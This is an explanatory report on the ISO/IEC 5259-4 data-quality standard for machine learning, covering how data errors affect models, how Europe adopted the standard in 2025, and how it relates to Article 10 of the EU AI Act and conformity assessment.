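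The company can address the shortage of older patients in three ways, each with a drawback. It can collect about 2,570 more scans from people over 65, which would bring their share to 30%. It can discard 6,000 scans of younger people, which reaches the same share immediately but shrinks the dataset to 4,000. Or it can count each older patient's scan 2.5 times in training and give the others less weight, which costs almost nothing but adds no new information. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Big Data to Fast Data* that simply duplicating examples from a small class does not properly solve imbalance and can make a model worse.

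If the company collects the new scans mainly from an emergency ward, nearly all the older patients in the dataset may have fractures, and the model could learn to treat signs of age as signs of injury. The dataset would then have the right mix of ages but still be bad. It would fail the METRIC framework's stricter definition of coverage, which requires balance within each group.

The company draws a fresh sample for validation because the radiologist has already corrected the original 500 labels. It also looks for the cause of the errors in its own process. It should repeat the exercise when conditions change, such as when hospitals replace their scanners. Reis and colleagues, who write about data for cars, similarly note that datasets lose relevance as the world changes and that data from one sensor setup may not suit another.

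The company therefore decides who the intended patients are, whose reading of a scan counts as correct, how many errors it tolerates and how sure it wants to be. Part 2 provides for reports that set out the requirements, measures, results and verdict, so a customer who reads one can at least see that the company chose 5% and ask why.

### How bad data affect a model

*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* reports an experiment from October 2026 that measured some of the damage bad data can do. The researchers used 745,380 synthetic patient records, made to resemble hospital data, to train a model to predict which patients would fall. They divided the records into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test data. Then they added errors that hospitals might make to the test data. They deleted medical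 details, as if a transfer between databases had failed halfway, left out nursing assessments for certain age groups, entered wrong risk levels, misspelt diagnosis codes and lowered some patients' ages by 100 years.

The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who fell than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

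| Share of damaged values | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.879 |
| 1% | 0.878 |
| 5% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 0.856 |
| 25% | 0.826 |
| 50% | 0.776 |

A few errors therefore did little harm, and the model still performed much better than chance even when the data was severely damaged. The quality measures fell along with the model's score, but by very different amounts. At 50% damage, the check for values outside the permitted range had dropped by 0.5 and syntactic accuracy by only 0.025. A hospital could not have worked out from either figure how much worse its predictions had become. The researchers applied all five kinds of error together, so the results do not show which did the most damage.

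Another limit of the experiment is that the model learned from clean data, and the researchers never changed the records of who had fallen. They measured what happens when a well-trained model receives bad inputs, as it might in a careless hospital. Training on bad data could do more harm or less. A model with enough examples can often average out random errors, but it cannot distinguish a mistake that labellers make every time from the truth.

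#### Label errors

Wrong labels in the test data also distort the scores people use to judge models. If 4% of the X-ray company's test labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 96%, because it would disagree with every wrong label. A model that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score 100%, and the company would then choose the worse model.

Random errors are less dangerous. Suppose one model is right on 97% of scans and another on 99%. If 4% of the test labels were wrong at random, the models would score about 93.2% and 95.1%. Both would look worse than they are and the gap would be slightly smaller, but the better model would still come first. A company with a limited budget should correct its test labels before its training labels, because it needs accurate test labels to find out whether any other improvement has worked.

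#### Duplicates

Reis and colleagues name a large number of near-identical examples as one cause of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data. Such examples are a constant problem in driving data, because cars repeatedly record the same ordinary scenes, while dangerous situations are rare.

Copies that appear in both the training and the test data are worse, because they hide the overfitting. The final draft of Part 2 describes the usual warning sign as a large difference between a model's errors on its training data and on separate test data, but with shared copies the test data are no longer separate. Suppose a fifth of the X-ray company's test scans also appear in its training data, and the model has memorised them. If it is right on 90% of the other scans, it will score 92% overall. This overlap is easy to miss in medical images, because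 two scans of the same patient may look almost alike without being exact copies. The company can avoid the problem by keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set, either training or test.

#### Unrepresentative data

Average accuracy may not show the effect of a missing group. Suppose the fracture model is right on 95% of scans from patients up to 65 and 80% of scans from older patients. On data like the company's, where 12% of patients are over 65, it would be right 93.2% of the time. Among the intended patients, it would be right 90.5% of the time, and most of the errors would be on older patients' scans.

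*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* cites two cases from medicine. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues found that AI systems for skin disease performed worse on darker skin. Both teams found the weakness by testing on data from outside the original collection. A measure of representativeness can reveal such a gap before training, but only if the developer has recorded the relevant attribute, such as the hospital or the skin tone.

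### Does following a standard improve the result?

ISO lists better reliability and safety of machine-learning models among the benefits of Part 2. The evidence above makes that plausible, since data errors harm models and the measures can detect many of them. But organisations don't need a standard to measure their data, and those that follow one may still measure the wrong things.

A 2021 study by Fernando Gualo and colleagues, reported in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, came closer to testing the claim. They assessed data in three organisations against ISO/IEC 25012 and the companion measurement standard, ISO/IEC 25024, and concluded that assessment and certification had benefited all three. The slowest step was working out the rules that the data had to satisfy, which the standards leave to the user. The results are encouraging, but they do not show whether the benefits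 came from the standards or simply from paying attention to the data. They also concern the older standards, not the 5259 series.

A better test would give comparable teams the same raw data and budget, have half of them follow ISO/IEC 5259-4, and compare the resulting models on data no team had seen. Comparing products already on the market would be cheaper, but enough companies would have to be using the standards. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* reports that hardly anyone uses the official measures.

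## How and when did Europe adopt the standard?

CEN approved ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a European standard on 18 May 2025, ten months after the international text came out. It followed its usual procedure for adopting a finished ISO text and left the contents unchanged.

### The agreements with ISO and IEC

Each national standards body in Europe can adopt an international standard, ignore it or keep a different standard of its own, so a company that sells in several countries may have to follow several standards. But CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the rulebook for technical work in both organisations, requires their national members to implement a European standard as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

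CEN and ISO signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991, which CEN-CENELEC's *CEN Cooperation with ISO* describes as a way to prevent duplicated work and save time. CENELEC has a similar agreement with IEC, known as the Frankfurt Agreement since its revision in 2016. Before European experts draft anything, the rulebook requires them to find out whether a published international text would be acceptable.

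CEN and ISO can develop a standard together and vote on it in parallel, or one can adopt a text the other has already published, as CEN did with ISO/IEC 5259-4. CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), a set of training slides, reports that CEN adopted 84 ISO texts in 2023, 80 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. ISO adopted only nine CEN texts in 2025.

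CEN and CENELEC prefer to adopt a text without changes. About 35% of CEN's standards are identical to ISO's, while modified ISO texts make up 0.17%. The European edition of ISO/IEC 5259-4 contains an endorsement notice, a short statement that they approved the text "without any modification". This is the normal outcome, not a sign of unusual confidence in the drafters.

### From the enquiry to the approval

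JTC 21, whose secretariat is at Danish Standards, handled the text in Europe. The committee first had to put the project to a vote. A new European project normally needs at least five members willing to work on it, but CEN and ISO waive this condition for unmodified ISO texts, presumably because the text is already written.

The next step was the public enquiry, in which the national bodies publish a draft, collect comments and vote on it. A standard written in Europe usually then goes to a second vote on the final text, but CEN skips that vote for an unmodified ISO text if the first vote is positive.

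DIN (2025) published the German draft on 31 January 2025. Lithuania opened its consultation the same day and closed it on 3 April, and the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) records no comments. The consultation lasted about nine weeks rather than the 12 that European rules set for the enquiry, probably to give the Lithuanian body time to prepare its vote. The German draft's edition date is March 2025, two months before any European standard existed, so an early 2025 date in a catalogue may refer only to the draft.

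The result was known by mid-May. JTC 21 met in Stavanger, Norway, from 12 to 15 May, with more than 160 participants. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the national bodies had voted for Parts 1 to 4 of the 5259 series. It listed the four titles but did not give a tally or say who had led the drafting.

According to the cover page of EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025, CEN approved the standard on 18 May, a Sunday three days after the meeting ended. The vote had already taken place, so this is probably the date of ratification, when CEN's Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, formally notes the result. The final text became available on 21 May, and the foreword required members to make it a national standard by November 2025.

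### Who voted

No EU institution had a vote, because only the national members vote. The European Commission can send observers to technical committees and to the open sessions of the Technical Board.

In a joint committee such as JTC 21, either CEN or CENELEC handles the voting on each project. CEN handled the vote on this standard, which is why the cover page names only CEN. Approval in CEN requires at least 55% of the votes cast to be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. These figures come from the January 2026 edition of the CEN-CENELEC rules, which does not list them among its changes from the 2025 edition.

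The population condition gives countries outside the EU considerable weight. In the 2026 figures, Türkiye has the largest share, 13.6%, just ahead of Germany with 13.3%. The United Kingdom has 11.0%, more than France. Together, the seven members from outside the EU have about 28% of the total population.

When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN's *Voting policy* has CEN also count separately the votes of members from the European Economic Area (the EU states and a few neighbours, including Norway and Iceland, that take part in the EU's single market). If the two results differ, the separate count decides. CEN probably did not use this count for ISO/IEC 5259-4. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard, and *ČSN EN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), an entry on the Czech shop technickenormy.cz, marks it as "not harmonised".

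The foreword lists all 34 national members as bound to implement the text. This explains the figure of "more than 30 European countries" in the report 第一财经 (Yicai) carried.

### What the members have to do

A member can implement a European standard by publishing the identical text under a national number or by announcing that it endorses the text. It may translate the standard, but it may not change the technical content, restrict the standard's use or leave out any part. Members usually have six months to implement the standard after the text becomes available. A member that voted against the standard has the same duties if the standard passed in the count of all members.

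Conflicting national standards had to be withdrawn, but there were probably few, if any. A national standard conflicts with a European one only if it has the same scope and its requirements clash with the European ones. ISO/IEC 5259-4 covers a narrow and fairly new subject, and the pages available for free contain recommendations rather than requirements.

The restriction on future work may matter more. Members observe a "standstill" from the start of a European project until the resulting standard is withdrawn. During that time, they may not publish a new national standard that departs from the European one. For example, the French standards body could not issue its own process for the same purpose if it contradicted the European one, unless the Technical Board released it from the standstill. CEN and CENELEC also may not let one European standard conflict with another, so they must take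 EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 into account when they write their own standards on data.

CEN and CENELEC review the standards they write at least every five years, but they leave the review of adopted texts to ISO and IEC, so they don't plan to review this one themselves. European experts who want to improve the standard will therefore normally have to work through SC 42, the international committee, alongside experts from China and elsewhere. Some already do. DIN (2025) lists a single German working group on data as responsible for the standard, with counterparts in both JTC 21 and SC 42.

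These duties do not apply to companies. The rules bind members only within their legal powers as standards bodies, which do not include telling a software company how to label its X-rays. Companies can ignore the standard unless a contract or a law refers to it. The rules also do not require companies to report whether they use the standard, so the number of national adoptions does not show how many companies use it.

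### The national versions

The adoption made the text cheaper in some places. EVS sells the European version for 24.80 euros, including tax, against 212.09 euros for the ISO/IEC version of the same text. The Czech version, also in English, costs 16.59 euros. The German edition starts at 124.80 euros, but a small company whose staff would otherwise have to work from English may find the German text worth the higher price.

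The table gives the dates of several national versions, with the main international and European dates for comparison.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2024 | Date of the international standard in the Estonian catalogue |
| 24 July 2024 | Britain adopts the ISO/IEC text directly |
| 31 January 2025 | The enquiry opens in Germany and Lithuania |
| 1 March 2025 | Canada adopts the ISO/IEC text |
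| 18 May 2025 | CEN approves the European standard |
| 21 May 2025 | The European text becomes available |
| 2 June 2025 | The Estonian version takes effect |
| 9 June 2025 | Britain releases its version of the European standard |
| 1 July 2025 | Date of the Slovenian version |
| September 2025 | Date of the German edition |
| 1 October 2025 | The Czech version appears |
| November 2025 | Deadline for all 34 members |
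| 30 April 2026 | The Serbian version appears |

Britain adopted the text twice. The reseller en-standard.eu's page *BS ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024* (2024) dates the first British version nine days after ISO/IEC published the original. The rules let a member adopt an international standard directly while no European version exists, provided it implements the European version later. The second British version followed within a year, according to en-standard.eu's *BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025* (2025). The "EN" in its name marks its European status, but the ISO/IEC text is the same.

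Serbia, by contrast, published the standard five months after the deadline, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *SRPS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2026* (2026). Members are obliged to adopt the standard but do not always do so on time, so a claim that more than 30 countries had adopted it by the end of 2025 would have needed checking country by country.

The standard has also spread beyond the 34 members of CEN and CENELEC. Canada adopted the text two and a half months before CEN did, as shown by *CSA ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025-03-01* (2025), the entry for the Canadian version in the online shop of DIN, the German standards body. In January 2026, Albania opened a project to adopt the European version, according to *prSSH EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025* (2026) from DPS, the country's standards directorate.

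### Other AI standards from ISO and IEC

JTC 21 had adopted international documents this way several times before. At the Stavanger meeting it reviewed the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published so far, eight of which came from ISO and IEC. Those eight included every full European standard on the list, because the three documents written in Europe were technical reports, which provide information and which members need not publish nationally.

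The table shows those five standards, the four parts of the 5259 series that followed, and a later adoption, ISO/IEC 42001.

| International standard | Subject | International edition | European edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terminology | 2022 | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23053 | Framework for machine-learning systems | 2022 | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 8183 | Data life cycle | 2023 | 2024 |
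| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | 2023 | 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | 2023 | 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 5259-1 to 5259-4 | Data quality | 2024 | 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | 2023 | 2026 |

The European edition of ISO/IEC 5259-4 came a year after the international one, as with most of these standards. JTC 21 adopted the first four parts of the series together, and Estonia's versions of all four took effect on the same day. The adoption of Part 4, the Chinese-led part, therefore does not suggest a judgement on that document in particular.

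Such an adoption can change little, as with ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. JTC 21 agreed in May 2025 to hold a ballot on adopting it, and EVS (2026) lists the Estonian version as valid from 1 April 2026. The German edition followed in August, according to DIN (2026). Britain already had the 2023 text, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) states that the two versions have no technical differences. Customers who own the old version and bought the new one by mistake can ask BSI for a refund.

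### Was there a later decision in 2026?

Fan Kefeng spoke a year and a half after CEN's approval, so a more recent European decision might have prompted the announcement. The Serbian publication of April 2026 is the latest dated adoption in the table of national versions, but it does not fit the description of an act of "relevant EU institutions". The adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 involved the relevant European organisations, but that is a different standard.

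A more promising candidate is EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems that also covers data quality. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* calls it the first European standard developed to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records a Commission decision on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, with effect from 14 October 2026, less than six weeks before the Chinese press conference.

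But EN 18286 is a different document, written in Europe, and it is the only standard listed in the database entry. Both Chinese statements clearly identified ISO/IEC 5259-4. If the Commission's decision had also covered that standard, Fan could have made a much stronger claim than "an important technical reference", and would have had every reason to.

The May 2025 approval matches the Chinese statements on both the standard and the number of countries. The delay is not especially puzzling, because SAMR's press conference covered several years of Chinese work on AI standards.

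## Does following the standard show compliance with the EU AI Act?

A company that follows EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 is not presumed to comply with the AI Act. Only a standard that the Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the Official Journal can create that presumption, and this one was not originally written in response to a request. The standard covers much of the practical work that Article 10 requires, especially preparing and labelling data, but contains little on bias and nothing specific on fundamental rights.

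### From request to presumption

Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to the text reprinted in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024). For example, conforming to a standard on labelling would not create a presumption that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements.

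In EU law, a "harmonised standard" is one that a European standards organisation adopts in response to a request from the Commission. CEN's members harmonised their national standards in the ordinary sense when they adopted the same text of ISO/IEC 5259-4, but that alone does not make it a harmonised standard in the legal sense.

Once the presumption of conformity applies, public authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Without it, a company has to defend its own approach line by line, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) put it in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. The presumption therefore means that an inspector who doubts the X-ray company's data has to show what is wrong with them, instead of the company having to show why they are good enough. It does not excuse bad data, because the inspector can still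 rebut it with evidence.

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Two years later, it replaced that request with one that reflects the final law. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), calls for standards on ten subjects, the second of which is the governance and quality of datasets. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, although CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays the year before.

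ISO/IEC 5259-4 does not pass this first step, because CEN adopted it under its general arrangement with ISO, not in response to a Commission request. The European foreword mentions no such request, and the EVS entry likewise links the standard to no EU law. Although CEN approved the text five weeks before the June 2025 request, it could have offered the standard in response to the 2023 request, which was then in force, and evidently did not.

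The standard would also have needed different contents. Under the June 2025 request, each harmonised standard must refer to the request and include an Annex Z, which matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the Act. Each standard must also separate the clauses a company needs for legal compliance from the rest and, where applicable, include criteria an assessor can verify objectively. The standards on data must cover every element of Article 10. CEN can add an Annex Z to an international text, but the text has to contain suitable clauses for the annex to list.

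The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's scientific service. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* states that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot provide the presumption of conformity. The freely available clauses of ISO/IEC 5259-4 contain only recommendations and possibilities, so CEN would probably have had to rewrite the text as well as add an annex.

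A standard that answers a request then goes to the Commission for review. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said its own AI Office would review the AI standards, with support from the JRC. (Bisconti and Galisai describe a check by outside consultants, which the Commission has used for other standards.) The reviewers will check whether a standard guarantees the level of protection the Act requires and complies with the request. In February 2025, about a dozen officials rehearsed the review on every draft that existed. CEN's vote on ISO/IEC 5259-4 involved no such review.

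The Ombudsman's inquiry began when Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate the writing of standards that have legal effect. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration on 25 November, the day after SAMR's press conference. The complaint concerned the legal force of cited standards, which EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 lacks.

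Citation in the Official Journal is the last step before the presumption applies. Even afterwards, the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

There is no sign that the Commission has cited EN ISO/IEC 5259-4. In its reply to the Ombudsman, dated 12 February 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Commission said that the harmonised standards for the AI Act were still in development and therefore not yet in the Official Journal. The database entry on the Commission's October 2026 decision lists only EN 18286, the quality management standard.

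A commercial catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *2024/1689*, links six entries to the Act. These are three documents, each listed twice, on event logging, computer vision evaluation and quality management. The page is slightly out of date, since it still shows the quality management standard as a draft, but like the other records, it links no part of the 5259 series to the Act.

If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". One condition is that no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable period (Springlex, 2024). The Commission could borrow from ISO/IEC 5259-4, but the legal force would come from the specification rather than the standard.

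### Article 10, point by point

A company may meet a legal requirement without using a harmonised standard, so the contents of ISO/IEC 5259-4 still matter. The company has to work out alone how to meet any parts of Article 10 that they don't cover.

The table below follows the European Commission's *Article 10*, which includes the July 2026 amendments. Paragraph 2 covers the provider's practices, and paragraphs 3 and 4 cover the datasets. The ratings are based only on the standard's scope, definitions, principles and headings, so the clauses behind the paywall may add detail.

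| Provision | What the law requires | Does the standard cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | Attention to relevant design choices | Partly: choices about data, but not about the rest of the system |
| 10(2)(b) | Attention to how the provider collects data and where they come from | Yes: the acquisition stage and the role of data originator |
| 10(2)(b) | For personal data, attention to the original purpose of collection | Silent, apart from a general principle on privacy |
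| 10(2)(c) | Attention to preparation, such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation | Yes: this is the standard's main subject |
| 10(2)(d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Partly: the labelling specification defines what each label means |
| 10(2)(e) | Assessment of the availability, quantity and suitability of data | Yes: the requirements and planning stages |
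| 10(2)(f) | Examination for biases that may affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Partly: a fairness principle that refers to the organisation's own requirements; silent on fundamental rights |
| 10(2)(g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Partly: a general process for improving data |
| 10(2)(h) | Identification of data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, and of ways to address them | Partly: gaps relative to the organisation's own targets |
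| 10(3) | Data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Partly: a process for setting and checking targets, but no levels |
| 10(3) | Appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used | Partly: guidance on dataset composition |
| 10(4) | Account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting | Partly: the principle that data should suit the task |

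The standard matches Article 10 most closely on routine data work. Point (c) of the article nearly summarises the standard's clauses on data preparation, labelling and analytics.

The standard matches Article 10 much less closely where the law determines what the work must achieve. ISO/IEC 5259-4 helps an organisation meet its own data requirements, while Article 10 imposes requirements set by law. This difference explains most of the "partly" ratings in the table.

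#### Representativeness and errors

If the X-ray company sets targets for wrong labels and missing values but none for age, it can follow every stage of the standard, pass its own evaluation and approve the dataset, even though people over 65 make up 12% of the scans and 30% of the intended patients. Whether or not the plan has a target for age, Article 10(3) requires the data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the company intends the software to be used. The Act sets no minimum ratio, so the company and an authority could disagree about whether 12% is enough.

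The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may also limit the collection of more scans from older patients. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* points out that the AI Act requires relevant data, while the GDPR applies a stricter test of necessity and proportionality. A patient's full medical history might be relevant to a fracture model but still be more than the company may lawfully use. The standard's privacy principle does not settle how much data the company may use, because it refers to the organisation's own requirements.

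Article 10 of the Act requires datasets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary above the article, which is not legally binding, leaves out that qualification and says only "free of errors". The X-ray company's limit of 5% wrong labels could therefore be lawful. The standard lets the company stop work on a characteristic once it meets its own target, but an inspector enforcing the Act could ask why the target was not stricter. If a third doctor could have settled the 800 disputed scans at modest cost, the company would find it hard to argue that 4% was the best it could do.

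#### Bias and fundamental rights

The standard differs most from the law in its treatment of bias. Its scope mentions neither bias nor fundamental rights, and its fairness principle refers the organisation to its own policy. A company that makes software for sorting job applications might have a fairness policy that covers only differences between men and women. It would follow the principle by comparing men and women, but point (f) also requires it to look for biases likely to lead to any other discrimination that EU law prohibits, which in employment includes discrimination on grounds of age, disability and ethnic origin.

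Point (f) emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If employers mostly hire the people the software recommends, and the company trains the next version on records of successful employees, an early bias can reinforce itself. Checking the first dataset would not reveal this, so the company has to consider how people will use the product as well as what the data contains.

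To find out whether the software disadvantages an ethnic group, the company may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally forbids it to use. Article 4a, which replaced paragraph 5 of Article 10 in July 2026, provides an exception. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may use such data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It may not share the data with anyone else and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not earlier.

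ISO/IEC 5259-4 has no counterpart to these conditions, and the European drafters were not writing one either. Davenport (2025), who convened JTC 21's working group on data, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* why the group was not standardising the old paragraph 5. The paragraph was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and the committee lacked the knowledge to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into a standard. The group was, however, drafting a separate standard on bias in general, to which its data standard referred.

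#### Gaps and the place of use

Point (h) requires a provider to find the gaps in its data that prevent compliance with the Act. The evaluation step in ISO/IEC 5259-4 can reveal the shortage of older patients only if the company has decided to measure age. The step's usefulness for point (h) therefore depends on how well the company understood the law when it wrote its plan.

Under Article 10(4), a Chinese exporter that trained fracture software on scans from Guangzhou would have to consider whether patients, scanners and hospital routines in Europe differ in ways that affect the results. The standard's principle that data should suit the task supports the same check, but the Act specifically names the geographical and functional setting. A company that defined its task only as "finding fractures in adults" could easily overlook both.

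#### Writing the law into the plan

A company can close much of the gap between the standard and the AI Act by writing Article 10 into its own requirements, which the standard lets it choose. For example, it could set a target for each age group, list the legally protected characteristics to check, and describe the hospitals where the software will run. The standard's process would then help the company meet these legal requirements like any others. This is probably the best use of the standard for a provider preparing for the Act.

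The company would still have to decide for itself what the law means by "sufficiently representative" in the case of fractures and how far "the best extent possible" goes, because the standard doesn't cover either question. A good harmonised standard would at least set out how to reach and justify those decisions.

### When international standards fall short

Under Article 40, those who write the standards are to take account of existing international standards that are consistent with EU values, fundamental rights and interests. The June 2025 request also allows a harmonised standard to be based wholly or partly on an ISO or IEC text, provided the text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions, objectives and obligations. The criteria do not include which country's experts led the drafting.

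In the Commission's view, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, fails this test because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore requested a new standard. Similar reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 5259-4, and JTC 21 has likewise been writing a new standard, prEN 18284, for Article 10.

According to the JRC's analysis, existing international standards on AI tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses them, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. Judged by its own objectives, a hospital software company might reasonably accept a rare error that costs it little, even if the few patients affected suffer badly. The JRC also finds that international standards focus on organisations and their processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

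The JRC lists several things about data that it did not find in existing ISO/IEC work, the first of which is a link to risk management. If the X-ray company finds in its risk analysis that missed hip fractures in old people are the most dangerous error, its data measures should address them, for instance through extra hip scans and a stricter limit on wrong labels. ISO/IEC 5259-4 allows the company to set such targets, but its published principles do not include deriving them from risks to patients.

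The JRC also wants explicit criteria for choosing quality measures, and evidence that the chosen measures work. ISO/IEC 5259-4 leaves the choice to the organisation, although its framework produces records that could serve as evidence. The JRC published its analysis within months of the standard, and the passage on data does not name any ISO/IEC document, so it is best read as a criticism of the general approach, which ISO/IEC 5259-4 largely shares.

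European committees may not do much better on bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that experts disagree about what bias is and how to correct it, so worldwide agreement within ISO is especially difficult. CEN and CENELEC have EU fundamental rights law to guide them, but they risk producing standards that are either too vague to help or too rigid for the many uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt also doubt that private bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to settle such questions. ISO/IEC 5259-4 is therefore weak on bias more because the subject is difficult than because of who led the drafting.

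#### An attempt to map the series to Article 10

Aiyankovil and Lewis try to connect the 5259 series directly to the Act in *Harmonizing AI Data Governance*. Their method finds the passages where the two overlap and changes the standard's "should" to "must" and "the organization" to "the AI provider". It then records, in a form that software can read, which legal obligation each activity serves. An auditor could start from an obligation and find the data checks the provider carried out to meet it.

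Such a map would make a provider's records easier to use, and small companies could benefit most because they rarely have compliance departments. But giving a sentence a stronger verb does not make it cover more subjects. The method would turn the fairness principle of ISO/IEC 5259-4 into a duty to follow one's own fairness policy, which is still not what Article 10 requires. One of the paper's two examples becomes a duty to employ people with the necessary skills, a subject Article 10 does not mention.

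There is also some doubt about which text the researchers used, because their reference list cites a 2020 edition of ISO/IEC 5259 under a title that does not match any published part of the series. They describe their mappings as open to expert review, and a provider would be wise to get that review before relying on them.

### The case for "an important technical reference"

Fan Kefeng described the standard as a technical reference for compliance assessment and did not claim that it gives a presumption of conformity. This weaker claim has some support. The Act does not require providers to use harmonised standards, and its recitals describe them as a means of demonstrating conformity, which allows for other means. A provider that has no cited standard for its data must use another method.

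ISO/IEC 5259-4 is a sensible starting point for showing compliance with the EU AI Act. Article 11 of the Act requires a provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and a company that follows the standard can include the records it produces in doing so.

A provider could also argue that the standard reflects good practice. The Act's requirements apply in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the Commission's request describes as what experts accept as good practice, rather than the latest research. Approval by national bodies, first in ISO and IEC and then in CEN, is reasonable evidence that experts accept the standard. But following good practice in managing data does not by itself make a dataset representative.

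Other standards may also refer to EN ISO/IEC 5259-4. A harmonised standard on data could, for example, specify that providers organise their labelling according to it. The June 2025 request permits such references but limits their effect. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. If the other standard has different objectives, the harmonised standard must state this in its foreword and Annex Z. A reference would therefore give EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 a practical role but no presumption of conformity.

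Without the presumption of conformity, the value of the evidence depends on what it shows. An inspector would learn very little from a certificate or brochure stating that the X-ray company follows the standard, but a good deal from a dated record showing that a radiologist checked 500 randomly chosen labels and found 20 errors, and what the company did next. That record would be almost as useful if the company did not know ISO/IEC 5259-4 existed. The standard adds a known structure and vocabulary, which spares the inspector some of the difficulty that Bisconti and Galisai expect when every provider devises its own form of evidence.

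The inspector can still accept, question or reject the company's method. Without a harmonised standard, manufacturers of some products may also lose the option of carrying out the conformity assessment themselves.

Fan's claim that the standard *has become* an important reference is harder to defend, because Article 10 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One of its stated reasons was that standards were late. When Fan spoke, no provider in the EU yet had to show that its data met Article 10. Some providers may have been using ISO/IEC 5259-4 to prepare, but neither Chinese statement named any.

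## How will Europe assess high-risk AI systems, and with which data standard?

Providers of software for uses such as hiring will assess their own products, while outside bodies will assess medical devices and some biometric systems. The data standard meant for these assessments is prEN 18284, a European draft that was still unfinished when Fan Kefeng spoke in November 2026. EN 18286, the first standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act, covers quality management but not the quality of datasets, which prEN 18284 is meant to cover.

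### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 of the Act sets out the procedures. In the simplest, internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, confirms that it developed the product as documented, and then signs a declaration of conformity. Providers of software for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other sensitive uses in Annex III follow this procedure whether or not they have applied a standard. No outsider has to see the data before the product goes on sale, but market surveillance authorities can later demand access to the documentation and datasets.

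Biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, are the exception in Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state, must assess the system.

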